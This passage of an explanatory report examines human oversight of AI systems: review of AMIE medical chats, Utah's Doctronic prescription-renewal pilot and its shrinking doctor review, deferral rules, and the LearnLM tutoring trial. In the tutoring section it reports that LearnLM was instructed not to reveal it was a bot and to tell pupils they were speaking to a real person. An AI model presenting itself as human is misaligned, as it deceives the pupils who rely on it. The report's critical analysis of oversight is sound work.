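| What that doctor can do | Edit, approve or ask to see the patient | Stop the chat or correct it in the debrief |
| Who decides on treatment | The reviewing doctor | Another doctor, at the appointment |
| Doctors' time | About 40 percent less than a typed consultation | The whole chat, then a normal appointment |

Live supervision makes sense in an early trial, but it can't relieve a shortage of doctors if one doctor has to watch every chat and another still has to see the patient. The supervising physician also has to watch a system that rarely needs stopping, as Vasquez did in Tempe, and their attention would probably drift too.

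Later review saves time but leaves the patient alone with the AI. Suppose Ana types at 11 p.m. that the pain has spread to her chest and she is short of breath. Telling her to call an ambulance looks like individual medical advice, which the guardrail is supposed to remove, and the doctor may not open her note until the morning. A clinic would have to exempt emergencies from the guardrail and have AMIE alert someone who is awake. Google has trained AMIE to recommend emergency care, but no patient in Boston needed it, so nobody knows how reliably AMIE would recommend it to real patients.

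A reviewing doctor also has only text, which may not show that a patient looks grey or is struggling to breathe. In a pilot reported in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), AMIE's score for observing and examining patient actors rose from 42.5 percent by text to 70.4 percent with sound and video. Human doctors' scores rose from 26.2 to 55.0 percent. A recording might help the reviewer in the same way, but watching it would take longer than reading a note.

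Other services fall between the two. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a medical chatbot from the health company Alan, which excludes high-risk conversations. A general practitioner must rate each of its replies within 15 minutes, and can edit a reply or take over the chat. Before that review, a mistake can mislead the patient. Doctors sometimes check only a sample of an AI's decisions, as in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals, while some tutors approve every message an AI drafts before the pupil sees it.

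For a healthy adult with a sore throat, having a doctor review the chat later is probably enough if the AI can send emergencies to a person at once. There is much less reason to rely on later review for a feverish baby or someone who may be suicidal, since the Boston study excluded both. Trials with such patients should begin with a doctor watching live, and 100 uneventful chats would be far too few to justify leaving them alone with the AI.

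## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In Google's studies, a doctor reviewed every AMIE chat, either live or afterwards. Utah is testing a programme in which doctors would eventually check only a small share of an AI's decisions. The AI, from a company called Doctronic, renews prescriptions for people who have run out of refills. Utah announced the programme on 6 January 2026, although Deseret News (2026) reported that it had started in December.

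### What the state waived

State and federal laws normally allow only licensed professionals to prescribe. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can set aside particular state rules for one company for a limited time. Under the Utah Code, this arrangement is a regulatory mitigation agreement.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), signed in October 2025, sets out Doctronic's terms. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce its rules against unlicensed practice when the AI renews a prescription within the agreed limits. It also agreed not to enforce its conduct rules against a Doctronic doctor whose only part in a renewal is being the named prescriber. Patients keep their right to sue. Utah can't waive federal law, but the US Food and Drug Administration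 has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The AI can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including allergy tablets, birth control, antidepressants and blood thinners, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't renew controlled substances, injections or short courses of antibiotics, and it can't start a new drug or change a dose. Two of the permitted drugs, donepezil and memantine, treat dementia, so some patients may be unable to notice a mistake.

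### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose Ruth, who is 79 and has early Alzheimer's disease, is running out of apixaban, a blood thinner that protects her from strokes. She opens an account on Doctronic's website, which tells her that she is dealing with an AI and how to complain to the state. She proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle. The AI reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network with records of prescriptions and dispensed drugs. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the AI refers the case to a Utah doctor.

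Otherwise it asks her what the drug is for, how she takes it, whether it is working and whether she has side effects. It also asks about her other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, it recommends a renewal. If they conflict, or the case is too complicated, it passes her to a doctor. Ruth can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor before handing over the pills.

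Medical Economics (2026) reported that Doctronic charges $4 per renewal and offers a free video visit to patients the AI doesn't clear. The company said the fee covers identity checks and retrieving records, although under the agreement it was supposed to pay for those checks itself.

The interview relies on Ruth to report problems, but she may forget a fall or not realise that black stools can be a sign of bleeding. Her own doctor might know more but may not hear about the renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, though it sends the refill to Surescripts, where a connected record system can find it.

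### How the doctors' review shrinks

The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Which renewals a Doctronic doctor reviews | When |
|---|---|---|
| One | All, for the first 250 patients | Before the pharmacy receives the prescription |
| Two | All, for the next 1,000 patients | After the AI has sent the prescription |
| Three | 5 to 10 percent | Monthly |

In phase one, the doctor can stop a mistake. In phase two, the patient may already have taken the drug, so the doctor's review can only limit the harm, and the sooner it happens, the more it helps. In phase three, doctors don't review most patients' renewals.

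The signed agreement set the first round of reviews at 250 patients in total, although Medical Economics reported 250 for each class of drug. The state has since tightened the rule. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. The original drug list has at least nine categories, so if those are the groups, doctors would review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance.

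The new rule is much better because the old one could have let the AI renew blood thinners unsupervised after 250 renewals of allergy tablets and cholesterol drugs. The new test is still modest. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a serious error would be compatible with a true serious-error rate of up to 1.2 percent.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that Doctronic was still in phase one about seven months into the programme. In July, Perrone's (2026) *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. It is unclear whether any group of drugs has done so. The office's FAQ, which covers pilots approved in the autumn of 2026, explains how a group advances but does not give the current phase. The agreement's first year ended in October 2026, and continuing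 beyond it required a new decision from the office.

### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and escalated the other 28 percent. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed with it 91 percent of the time. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate in 97 percent of cases. Doctors thought 31 percent of the escalations were overly cautious.

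For 1,000 requests, those rates would give:

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second was satisfied | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither was satisfied | 22 |
| Escalated | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
| Escalated | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

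The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They may have been honest, but their employer needs high agreement to reach phase two. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

The 97 percent figure also favors the AI, because a second doctor reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second doctor could overrule the first doctor's doubts but had no chance to object to renewals the first had approved. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and questioned 9 percent of them, there would have been about 59 more doubtful cases.

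Utah officials noted in *Healthcare AI*, their slides for the medical licensing board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is a fair defence of the 91 percent, because no AI could agree with every doctor if the doctors disagree among themselves. But it also means a doctor's agreement is only a rough measure of safety. The doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if Ruth forgot to mention a fall, they would probably approve her renewal too.

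About three months into the trial, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk in its cases of disagreement as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the programme benefited patients.

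The original agreement also listed the rate at which doctors agreed with the AI as a benchmark, but set no minimum. The Utah Office of AI Policy did set minimums for Legion Health, whose AI renews some psychiatric drugs. Legion's doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98 percent of its first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000 to meet them. Doctronic's results would meet neither threshold, although a doctor who asks for a laboratory result isn't necessarily saying that the renewal is wrong.

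### When an AI should pass a case on

An AI that renews prescriptions has to decide which cases to keep. A sensible rule adapts the one from Sun and colleagues described earlier, with the cost of delay in place of the cost of the expert's time. The AI should defer a case to a human when

expected harm of the AI's decision > expected harm of the human's decision + cost of the delay.

Expected harm means the chance of a mistake multiplied by how bad the mistake would be. The rule has a long history in computer science. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) dealt with machines that classify patterns and can refuse a case. In its simplest form, the machine should refuse when its chance of being wrong is greater than a fixed penalty for refusing. That penalty is the same however well the human who gets the rejected case would do. *Predict Responsibly*, by David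 Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel (2018), introduced "learning to defer", in which the system's decision also depends on how well the human is likely to do. Deferring a renewal can itself cause harm if it delays the prescription, because a patient who runs out of apixaban may have a stroke.

These invented numbers, in arbitrary units of harm, show how the rule works and how it can fail:

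| Case | AI's expected harm | Doctor's expected harm plus delay | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood thinner | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 0.5% × 1,000 + 5 = 10 | The doctor |
| Allergy tablet | 2% × 10 = 0.2 | 0.5% × 10 + 1 = 1.05 | The AI |
| Blood thinner, overloaded doctor | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 2% × 1,000 + 10 = 30 | The AI |

The AI is as likely to make a mistake when renewing a blood thinner as when renewing an allergy tablet, but only the blood thinner renewal is worth a doctor's time to review.

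In the third case, doctors have too much to review, so they make more mistakes and patients wait longer. Deferring to them now does more harm than good. But a system that learned how accurate doctors are when they have time will keep sending them cases, which makes the queue longer and the doctors less accurate. Updating its estimates would lead the AI to decide the blood thinner renewal itself, which isn't a good answer either, because its decision is as risky as before. The company should hire more doctors or accept fewer patients.

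The rule also fails if the AI misjudges its chance of error. Suppose the AI puts its chance of error on the blood thinner at 0.5 percent when it is really 2 percent. It calculates an expected harm of 5, less than the doctor's 10, and keeps a case it should have passed to the doctor. To be trusted with this rule, an AI must be well calibrated, meaning that of the decisions it considers 2 percent likely to be wrong, about 2 percent are.

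Missing information can easily make an AI overconfident. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that a doctor may have stopped a drug at a recent visit while the old prescription still looks active in the pharmacy data. Nothing in that data would show an AI that the renewal is a mistake. The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a video visit. It recommended only that the company encourage patients to agree to one or the other, because about 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider and a strict requirement could exclude many of them.

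Utah's agreement requires Doctronic's AI to escalate when it finds conflicting information, when a case exceeds a preset level of complexity, or when the patient may have a complication from the drug. It doesn't require Doctronic to use this calculation. Fixed triggers are cruder than a learned estimate of harm, but a regulator can check them more easily.

Delay is often less harmful than it seems. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without a prescriber's approval, for either 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. If Ruth's pharmacist does this while a doctor reviews her case, she doesn't miss a dose, so there is much less reason for the AI to decide alone.

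Doctronic could reduce the 87 overly cautious escalations by lowering the AI's threshold for renewing. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But the AI would then also renew some of the 193 cases that doctors thought it was right to escalate, unless it can tell them from the 87. State officials don't seem impatient for a change, and called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, as quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The office also says that its agreements give companies nothing to gain from escalating less. This is hard to believe of Doctronic, which pays for a doctor's time whenever a patient takes up the free video visit. Human Progress, quoting the state's data sheet, reports that every patient whose renewal the AI declined got a telehealth appointment.

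### What a 10 percent sample misses

In phase three, doctors would review at most 10 percent of renewals, or 72 of the 720 in the example. A random sample of that size would include about two of the 22 renewals that neither doctor was happy with, and would miss about 58 of all 65 that the first doctor questioned. A 5 percent sample would include only about one of the 22.

Most of those doubtful renewals are probably harmless. But if one of the 720 were dangerous, a 10 percent sample would miss it nine times out of ten, and even if the sample included it, the monthly review might come too late for the patient.

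The state could reply that the sample is meant to show whether the AI is getting worse, not to catch every mistake. Even for that, 72 cases are too few. Suppose the office investigates whenever a sample contains five or more renewals that both doctors would doubt. If the true rate doubled from 3 to 6 percent, the sample would reach five only about 43 percent of the time. (Fierce Healthcare described phase two as a 10 percent sample, but the agreement requires a doctor to review every renewal in that phase.)

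A better sample would include more of the riskier renewals. Doctors could keep reviewing every blood thinner renewal and every case that the AI nearly escalated, and check fewer renewals of allergy tablets. They would still need some random checks, because otherwise nobody would find the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. The state could also compare renewals with later hospital admissions, which might reveal harm that a reviewer reading the AI's interview can't see.

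Ending most reviews would spare doctors about 648 reviews for every 1,000 requests, so they could spend more time on the 280 cases the AI escalates. They would also be less likely to approve a long run of good renewals without reading them. A doctor who reviews 72 cases carefully might find more errors than one who clicks through 720, but nobody in Utah has tested this.

### The medical board's objections

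On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued mainly that a refill is a medical decision, not paperwork, because someone has to check whether the dose is still right, the drug still works and it clashes with any new one. Without that check, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

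The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the AI assesses each patient, and that a doctor was approving every renewal. Officials also reminded the board that its role is advisory, and suggested that the members had sidestepped the state's open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

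The board was worried about what comes after phase one, and the doctor's approval covers only phase one. Perrone reported that the five people then overseeing the programme were AI specialists, none of them doctors. The state's reply doesn't contradict this, because consulting doctors before launch doesn't give them a say afterwards.

The board's argument is weaker as a description of ordinary care. In its memo, the office noted that a doctor covering for a colleague may approve refills from a queue with little individual review. It also cited an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Some of them stop because getting a refill is too much trouble. If the alternative to Doctronic is no renewal, a slightly less careful check could still save lives.

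But the memo also concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is what the programme treats. The office played down the need for health records because the drug list already left out the drugs for which they matter most. Yet it later proposed up-to-date laboratory results for patients on apixaban and other blood thinners, and a blood test for those on the diuretic chlorthalidone. Under the proposals, Ruth would answer questions about bleeding before every refill, receive only 30 days' supply at first, visit a doctor after about three months and have a doctor's review twice a year after that.

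The medical board didn't get the suspension it asked for, but its members and those of the state's pharmacy board got several changes. The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills, and introduced the separate count for each group of drugs. The medical board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office. The American College of Physicians (2026) wrote to the board in June to support stronger safeguards. Consulting the board before any patient used the system would have been easier.

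### From refills to first prescriptions

Utah expanded its experiments in October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three additions. August AI will renew routine prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women, but neither had started by 8 October. The third, Nolla Health, goes further by letting its AI write a patient's first prescription.

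Nolla's AI examines photographs of an adult's face and chooses among approved creams for mild or moderate acne. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample. The state's FAQ gives a different timetable for pilots of this kind, with two doctors approving each prescription at first and weekly reviews in the second stage. Before moving to the next stage, the AI must match the doctors at least 95 percent of the time and never break one of its absolute limits.

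Doctronic renews a treatment that a human chose, whereas Nolla's AI also makes the diagnosis. But starting a drug isn't always riskier than renewing one, since a needless acne cream is usually less dangerous than a needless blood thinner. The FAQ requires any severe injury or critical failure to be reported to regulators within 24 hours, after which a doctor must again review every prescription. Reducing review is easier to justify if the state can restore it that quickly.

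The state has also tried to strengthen its oversight. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that it was bringing in outside evaluators, who will also vet new proposals. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, had warned about this kind of growth. She said that most of Doctronic's drugs are low risk, but that people who accept one use of AI soon find they have accepted many. Utah went from refills to first prescriptions in under a year, and at one point asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois,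 questions whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs federal approval and whether federal law lets an AI prescribe at all.

### Insurance for the AI's mistakes

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. The state requires companies in its pilots to carry such insurance or to insure themselves. Insurance helps because a patient might win a claim against a young company that can't pay. Self-insurance is less reassuring because it depends on the company still having the money.

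An insurance policy doesn't settle who was at fault. An insurer usually pays only if the insured company is legally responsible, and a court would first have to decide how to apply negligence law to a decision made by software. Mello says that courts haven't worked this out, mostly because nobody has brought them such a case. The payout would also depend on the policy's coverage limit and exclusions. If a court found that federal law doesn't allow an AI to prescribe, the insurer might argue that it had never agreed to cover AI prescribing.

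For months, however, the company stated in its terms of service that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, the office found. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals. According to its FAQ, companies in the pilots now may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

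Every prescription goes out under a human doctor's licence, but in phase three that doctor might never see it. A patient could sue the doctor over a renewal, but the state's licensing division has promised not to enforce its conduct rules against someone who was only the named prescriber. The office assures the public that licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the original agreement.

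Suppose the AI renews Ruth's apixaban in phase three and she bleeds badly. If the AI never asked about bleeding, the company would be mainly to blame for a poor interview. If it asked and Ruth forgot to mention her black stools, but her health record listed a recent bleed, the company would still have to explain why it relied on the memory of someone with dementia. The state would have to explain why it allowed that, even though Doctronic has agreed to cover the state's losses from the programme. A doctor who had reviewed the renewal and missed an obvious warning would share the blame. A doctor who had only let their name be used should not, but Ruth's family might well sue that doctor first, because the doctor's name is on the prescription.

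## Human tutors and AI teaching the same pupils

In a 2025 trial at five UK secondary schools, a human tutor checked every message an AI wrote before the pupil saw it, whereas Utah intends doctors to check only a small share of an AI's prescription renewals. The school trial used LearnLM, a version of Gemini that Google had trained for teaching, and tutors from Eedi, whose maths website hundreds of UK schools use in lessons. A year earlier, researchers at Stanford University had tested the opposite arrangement, in which a human tutor taught and an AI tool called Tutor CoPilot suggested wording.

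| | LearnLM | Tutor CoPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes to the pupil | The AI drafts every message | The tutor |
| What the other one does | The tutor approves, edits or replaces each draft | The AI suggests three replies when the tutor presses a button |
| Whose mistakes reach the pupil if the tutor is careless | The AI's | Mostly the tutor's own |
| Pupils | 165, aged 13 to 15 | 1,013, in US grades 3 to 6 |
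| Tutors | 17 qualified teachers | 783 full-time tutors |

### How a LearnLM session worked

Each of Eedi's questions has four possible answers, and each wrong one matches a particular misconception, so a wrong choice shows what the pupil misunderstands. For example, one question asks for the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2. The answer is 16, but a pupil who thinks that −2 squared is −4 will get 0.

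*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by McKee, Groot and colleagues at Google and Eedi, describes the seven weeks that followed. During that time, 91 of the pupils received a short written hint whenever they got the first question on a topic wrong. The other 74 went into a text chat with a tutor, which they could cancel and take the hint instead. For each chat, the website randomly selected whether the tutor wrote the messages or supervised LearnLM.

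LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and the likely misconception, with instructions to ask guiding questions without giving away the answer. The tutor had to revise each of LearnLM's drafts until they were happy to send it as their own, and took ultimate responsibility for what the pupil read.

The pupils had learned when they agreed to take part that tutors might use AI, but they couldn't tell which kind of chat they were in because the screen looked the same either way. Eedi instructed LearnLM not to reveal that it was a bot, and gave it a reply for rude pupils reminding them that they were "speaking to a real person". This was half true while a tutor approved every message, but it would be false if the tutor stopped. A 13-year-old who believes a teacher wrote a message also has less reason to question it.

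### What the pupils learned

| Pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Tutor alone | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on a second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row is the best test of learning, because the pupils had to solve something new without help. Pupils taught by LearnLM with a tutor did 5.5 percentage points better than those taught by tutors alone, but the 95 percent interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so tutors alone may have been slightly better. McKee and colleagues estimate a 93.6 percent probability that LearnLM's chats were better.

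That is encouraging for a small trial, but it may overstate how certain the result is. The comparison uses 704 answers from at most 74 pupils, and ten answers from one pupil are weaker evidence than one answer from each of ten pupils. The researchers adjusted for how well each pupil had done before the trial but describe no other adjustment for repeated answers from the same pupil. They also counted only pupils who reached the next topic on the same day, which works out at about 75 percent after a chat with a tutor alone and 70 percent after one with LearnLM. If slower pupils were more likely to run out of time after the AI's longer chats, LearnLM's score would look better than it should.

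The trial also didn't test an AI teaching by itself. A reader commenting on No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* pointed out that someone else revised LearnLM's messages, while nobody revised the human tutors' messages. Because a tutor could correct every message LearnLM wrote, the trial doesn't support the conclusion in Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* that AI can teach reliably "on its own".

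More recent evidence is less favourable to AI. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* (1 December 2026) reported that AI maths tuition was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. One AI tool in the study struggled to give pupils good feedback, according to Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026). Other tools may therefore not do as well as LearnLM did with expert tutors supporting it.

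### What the tutors changed

Tutors sent 74.4 percent of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. The figure is 76.4 percent if it includes drafts in which they changed only one or two characters, usually to delete an emoji.

The tutors changed 926 drafts. The most common reason was pacing (44.3 percent of edits), as LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a pupil had understood. One tutor described a child who had the right answer, was asked to dig deeper, and just wanted to leave. Another 19.5 percent of edits adjusted the tone, for example by removing false cheerfulness. McKee and colleagues present pacing and tone as the two main reasons, but their appendix attributes more edits to improving "factual or contextual clarity" (33.6 percent, about 311 drafts) than to tone. Most of these edits probably fixed vague questions rather than false statements.

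Tutors could do this because they had information that LearnLM lacked. One wanted to greet a pupil she had already helped twice, but LearnLM had no record of earlier chats. Tutors could also recognise from a few curt replies that a child was losing patience. Bibi Groot, who co-led the trial for Eedi, told The 74 that the AI had detailed information about what pupils had recently studied and struggled with (*AI tutors, with a little human help, offer 'reliable' instruction, study finds*). But the researchers' published instructions contain much less about the pupil, mainly a first name, a school year and a predicted score. Even a list of past mistakes wouldn't show that a pupil is upset today.

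The tutors' edits may not all have helped. Groot suspects that LearnLM did better because it made pupils explain their thinking, whereas experienced tutors diagnose the mistake and fix it quickly. If she is right, a tutor who cut the questions short may have removed some of the benefit, much as doctors' edits sometimes made AMIE's diagnoses worse. But a pupil who gets frustrated with the questions and gives up learns nothing. Researchers would have to compare edited and unedited chats to find out whether the edits helped, and this trial had no unedited ones.

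### Nobody searched the approved messages for errors

McKee and colleagues write that they audited all 3,617 drafts and found nothing harmful and only five factual errors, a rate of 0.1 percent. According to their methods, however, they looked for errors only in the 926 drafts that tutors had changed. They counted the drafts that tutors had approved unchanged and set them aside. Before looking for errors, they sorted the changed drafts by type of edit, with Gemini doing the first pass and tutors and researchers checking it.

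The search covered only the drafts that tutors had changed. Nobody searched the other 2,691, where any error a tutor missed would have gone straight to the pupil.

The 0.1 percent is therefore a minimum. If 1 in 100 of the approved drafts contained an error, there would be about 27 more, and the true rate would be

(5 + 27) ÷ 3,617 ≈ 0.9 percent.

There is no evidence that it was this high, and qualified maths teachers should be good at spotting wrong sums. But some of the five errors were easy to miss. In one draft, LearnLM asked whether a pupil was saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2. The tutor changed the 2 to a 3, which is correct and presumably what the pupil had said. In two others, LearnLM misstated which answer the pupil had chosen. A tutor who checked only the maths could overlook these.

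Eedi logged every draft, so it could estimate the error rate among approved drafts with little effort. If people who had not supervised the chats checked 300 approved drafts at random and found no errors, the rate would probably be below 1 percent, by the rule of three. The claim that no draft was harmful needs the same check, though a tutor would be much less likely to approve an obviously harmful message by accident.

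Small differences in the error rate matter over a school year. Daisy Christodoulou of No More Marking, who admires the trial, imagines a pupil who reads 50 AI messages in each of five maths lessons a week for 35 weeks. The pupil would see about 12 errors a year at the published rate and about 77 at 0.9 percent. She also notes that the tutors removed the errors they found, so the results don't show how those errors would have affected pupils' learning.

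### Tutor CoPilot and weaker tutors

In Tutor CoPilot, the tutor decides whether to use the AI. When a pupil makes a mistake, the tutor can press a button, and the software removes names from the conversation and sends it to a language model. The model suggests three replies, following a method that the researchers built by recording how experienced teachers reasoned about pupils' errors. The tutor can use one, edit it, ask for others or ignore them all, and the pupil never sees the tool.

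*Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI tool of the same name with 783 tutors who taught by text chat for a southern US school district. About half the tutors, chosen at random, got the tool. Pupils had to pass a short test at the end of each lesson before moving on. They were 4 percentage points more likely to pass when their tutor had the tool, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of tutors whom the tutoring company had rated lower. Tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year.

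The gain came from tutors clicking on the tool only about once a session, or roughly 2,000 times in 2,014 sessions. The gain may not last. Wang and colleagues planned to compare end-of-year maths scores, but pupils switched too often between tutors with and without the tool. They roughly estimate that a full year with it might raise scores by 0.024 standard deviations, which is very little.

Weaker tutors gained most, which makes sense because a suggested question was more likely to be better than what they would have written. But they are also less able to recognise a bad suggestion. The tool can't help tutors who are wrongly sure they don't need it, and the first version of Penda's assistant had the same limitation.

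The supervisors in the LearnLM trial were all qualified teachers, most with over ten years' experience. The trial doesn't show that less experienced tutors could supervise the AI equally well. A company that hired cheaper supervisors because the AI seemed reliable would be relying on a result that experts had helped to produce.

### When one tutor supervises many chats

Fourteen of the 17 tutors who worked with LearnLM said its most useful feature was letting them support several pupils at once. After the trial, McKee and colleagues ran a small simulation to see how many pupils a tutor could support at the same time. Six tutors did their usual job while six others pretended to be pupils and started a new chat every minute. Each round stopped when the tutor pressed a "HELP" button or left a chat waiting for more than a minute.

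Tutors working alone handled an average of 2.3 chats at once, compared with 3.5 when LearnLM wrote the drafts. But supervised chats took longer, 5.1 minutes instead of 3.9, so the number of chats an hour rose by only 16 percent:

Alone: 2.3 × 60 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 35
With LearnLM: 3.5 × 60 ÷ 5.1 ≈ 41

The estimated cost of a chat fell from about £1.00 to £0.86.

A typical supervised chat had about eight turns. If LearnLM drafted a message at each turn, a tutor with 41 chats an hour would have to approve about 330 drafts, or one every 11 seconds. In that time the tutor would have to remember who the pupil is, read the pupil's reply and check the draft against it.

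The simulation doesn't show that handling 3.5 chats at once is safe, because it stopped when tutors fell behind, not when they began to miss errors. A tutor can keep up by reading less carefully. Automation bias would make the problem worse, because three out of four drafts need no change. Eedi could plant mistakes in practice chats and measure how many its tutors catch at different workloads.

Tutors can also spend more of their time on the pupils who need it most. Gupta, Aleven and colleagues (2026) are studying a rule under which human tutors start conversations with lower-performing pupils and wait for the others to ask for help. Early evidence suggests that lower-performing pupils gain more from having a human involved. But under this rule, a high-performing pupil who has misunderstood something may not know to ask.

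Waiting for pupils to come forward can also mean that many never do. NSSA's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith*, a Stanford brief from August 2026, describes two US trials in which 40 to 47 percent of pupils left to work alone never opened an AI reading program. Regular check-ins from a human raised use, though not enough to improve reading. The brief recommends keeping a human in charge of tutoring, with AI in support. (One of its writers, Susanna Loeb, also helped to develop Tutor CoPilot.)

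### Less review in later trials

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a larger trial in spring 2026. Eedi's *Launched* gives its size as 1,525 pupils at 10 schools. As in the first trial, a tutor reviews every AI message before the pupil sees it. The new question is whether the AI teaches better when it knows the pupil's history. One group gets an AI that knows only about the current question, a second gets an AI that also knows the pupil's past results and misconceptions, a third gets a human tutor alone, and a fourth gets written and video material. According to the registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), each pupil stays in one group and takes a standard maths test before and after.

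This will be much better evidence about learning, but it can't show what the tutors' review contributes, because no group gets the AI without that review. Eedi promised results for the summer and then for September, but does not appear to have published them by early December.

Eedi already plans to reduce human review. Its head of education, Craig Barton, says in Eedi's *AI in Education #7* that the company wants to let the AI run independently, with a human moderator who is alerted when a conversation goes off track. The alerts would catch a pupil who was swearing or going in circles, but might miss a polite conversation in which the AI teaches something false and the pupil agrees. A tutor who reads every message would also see a pupil mention trouble at home, whereas a moderator would see it only if the software flagged it.

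Another trial that started in September 2026, *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026), seems to go some way towards this. It is a year-long study of Eedi with about 15,000 pupils in Years 7 to 9 at 28 UK schools. The AI starts a dialogue when a pupil answers incorrectly, and a human tutor joins when the pupil asks for help. The trial's registration doesn't mention a tutor approving the AI's messages. If no tutor does, pupils as young as 11 are getting less protection than the 13-to-15-year-olds in the first trial, and a child misled by the AI has no reason to ask for a tutor.

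There are reasonable safeguards besides having a human approve every message. In Sierra Leone, class teachers planned the lessons and walked around the room while pupils, often in pairs, chatted directly with Gemini. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that maths scores among 1,763 pupils rose by 0.258 standard deviations more with the AI than without it over eight weeks. Google also ran this study, and its announcement gives no error rate. Pupils who were already strong in maths gained most, which is a reason to watch the weaker ones more closely when nobody checks the messages.

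### Who answers for a wrong message?

If the tutor had approved the draft about the highest common factor of 6 and 9, a pupil who had correctly said 3 would have seen someone who seemed to be a teacher misquote their answer as 2 and ask them to explain it. A confident pupil would object, but a less confident one might decide that 3 was wrong.

The tutor had the job of checking the message and could easily have changed it. A tutor with one chat open would deserve most of the blame, but if the tutor had 330 drafts an hour to check, a good part of it would belong to whoever set that workload. Here that is Eedi, which both employs the tutors and runs the software. Its promise that a tutor takes "ultimate responsibility" therefore protects it less from blame than the same promise would protect a company whose software is supervised by a hospital's own doctors. Eedi also wrote the instructions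 and chose what information LearnLM received about the pupil, and Google trained the model, so both companies would have to explain a recurring error.

A class teacher can't read 30 private chats while running a lesson, and it would be unfair to blame them for a message they never saw. But the teacher sees the pupil the next day, and can notice that a child who could find common factors last week no longer can. Eedi makes this easier by giving teachers a summary of their pupils' misconceptions. Teachers' use of the platform also seems to affect learning. Barton reports that one trial of Eedi's ordinary platform, without the AI tutor, showed a benefit only after 12 months, and that a second found no significant effect. Eedi attributes the difference to teachers, only a third of whom used the platform in class in the second trial.

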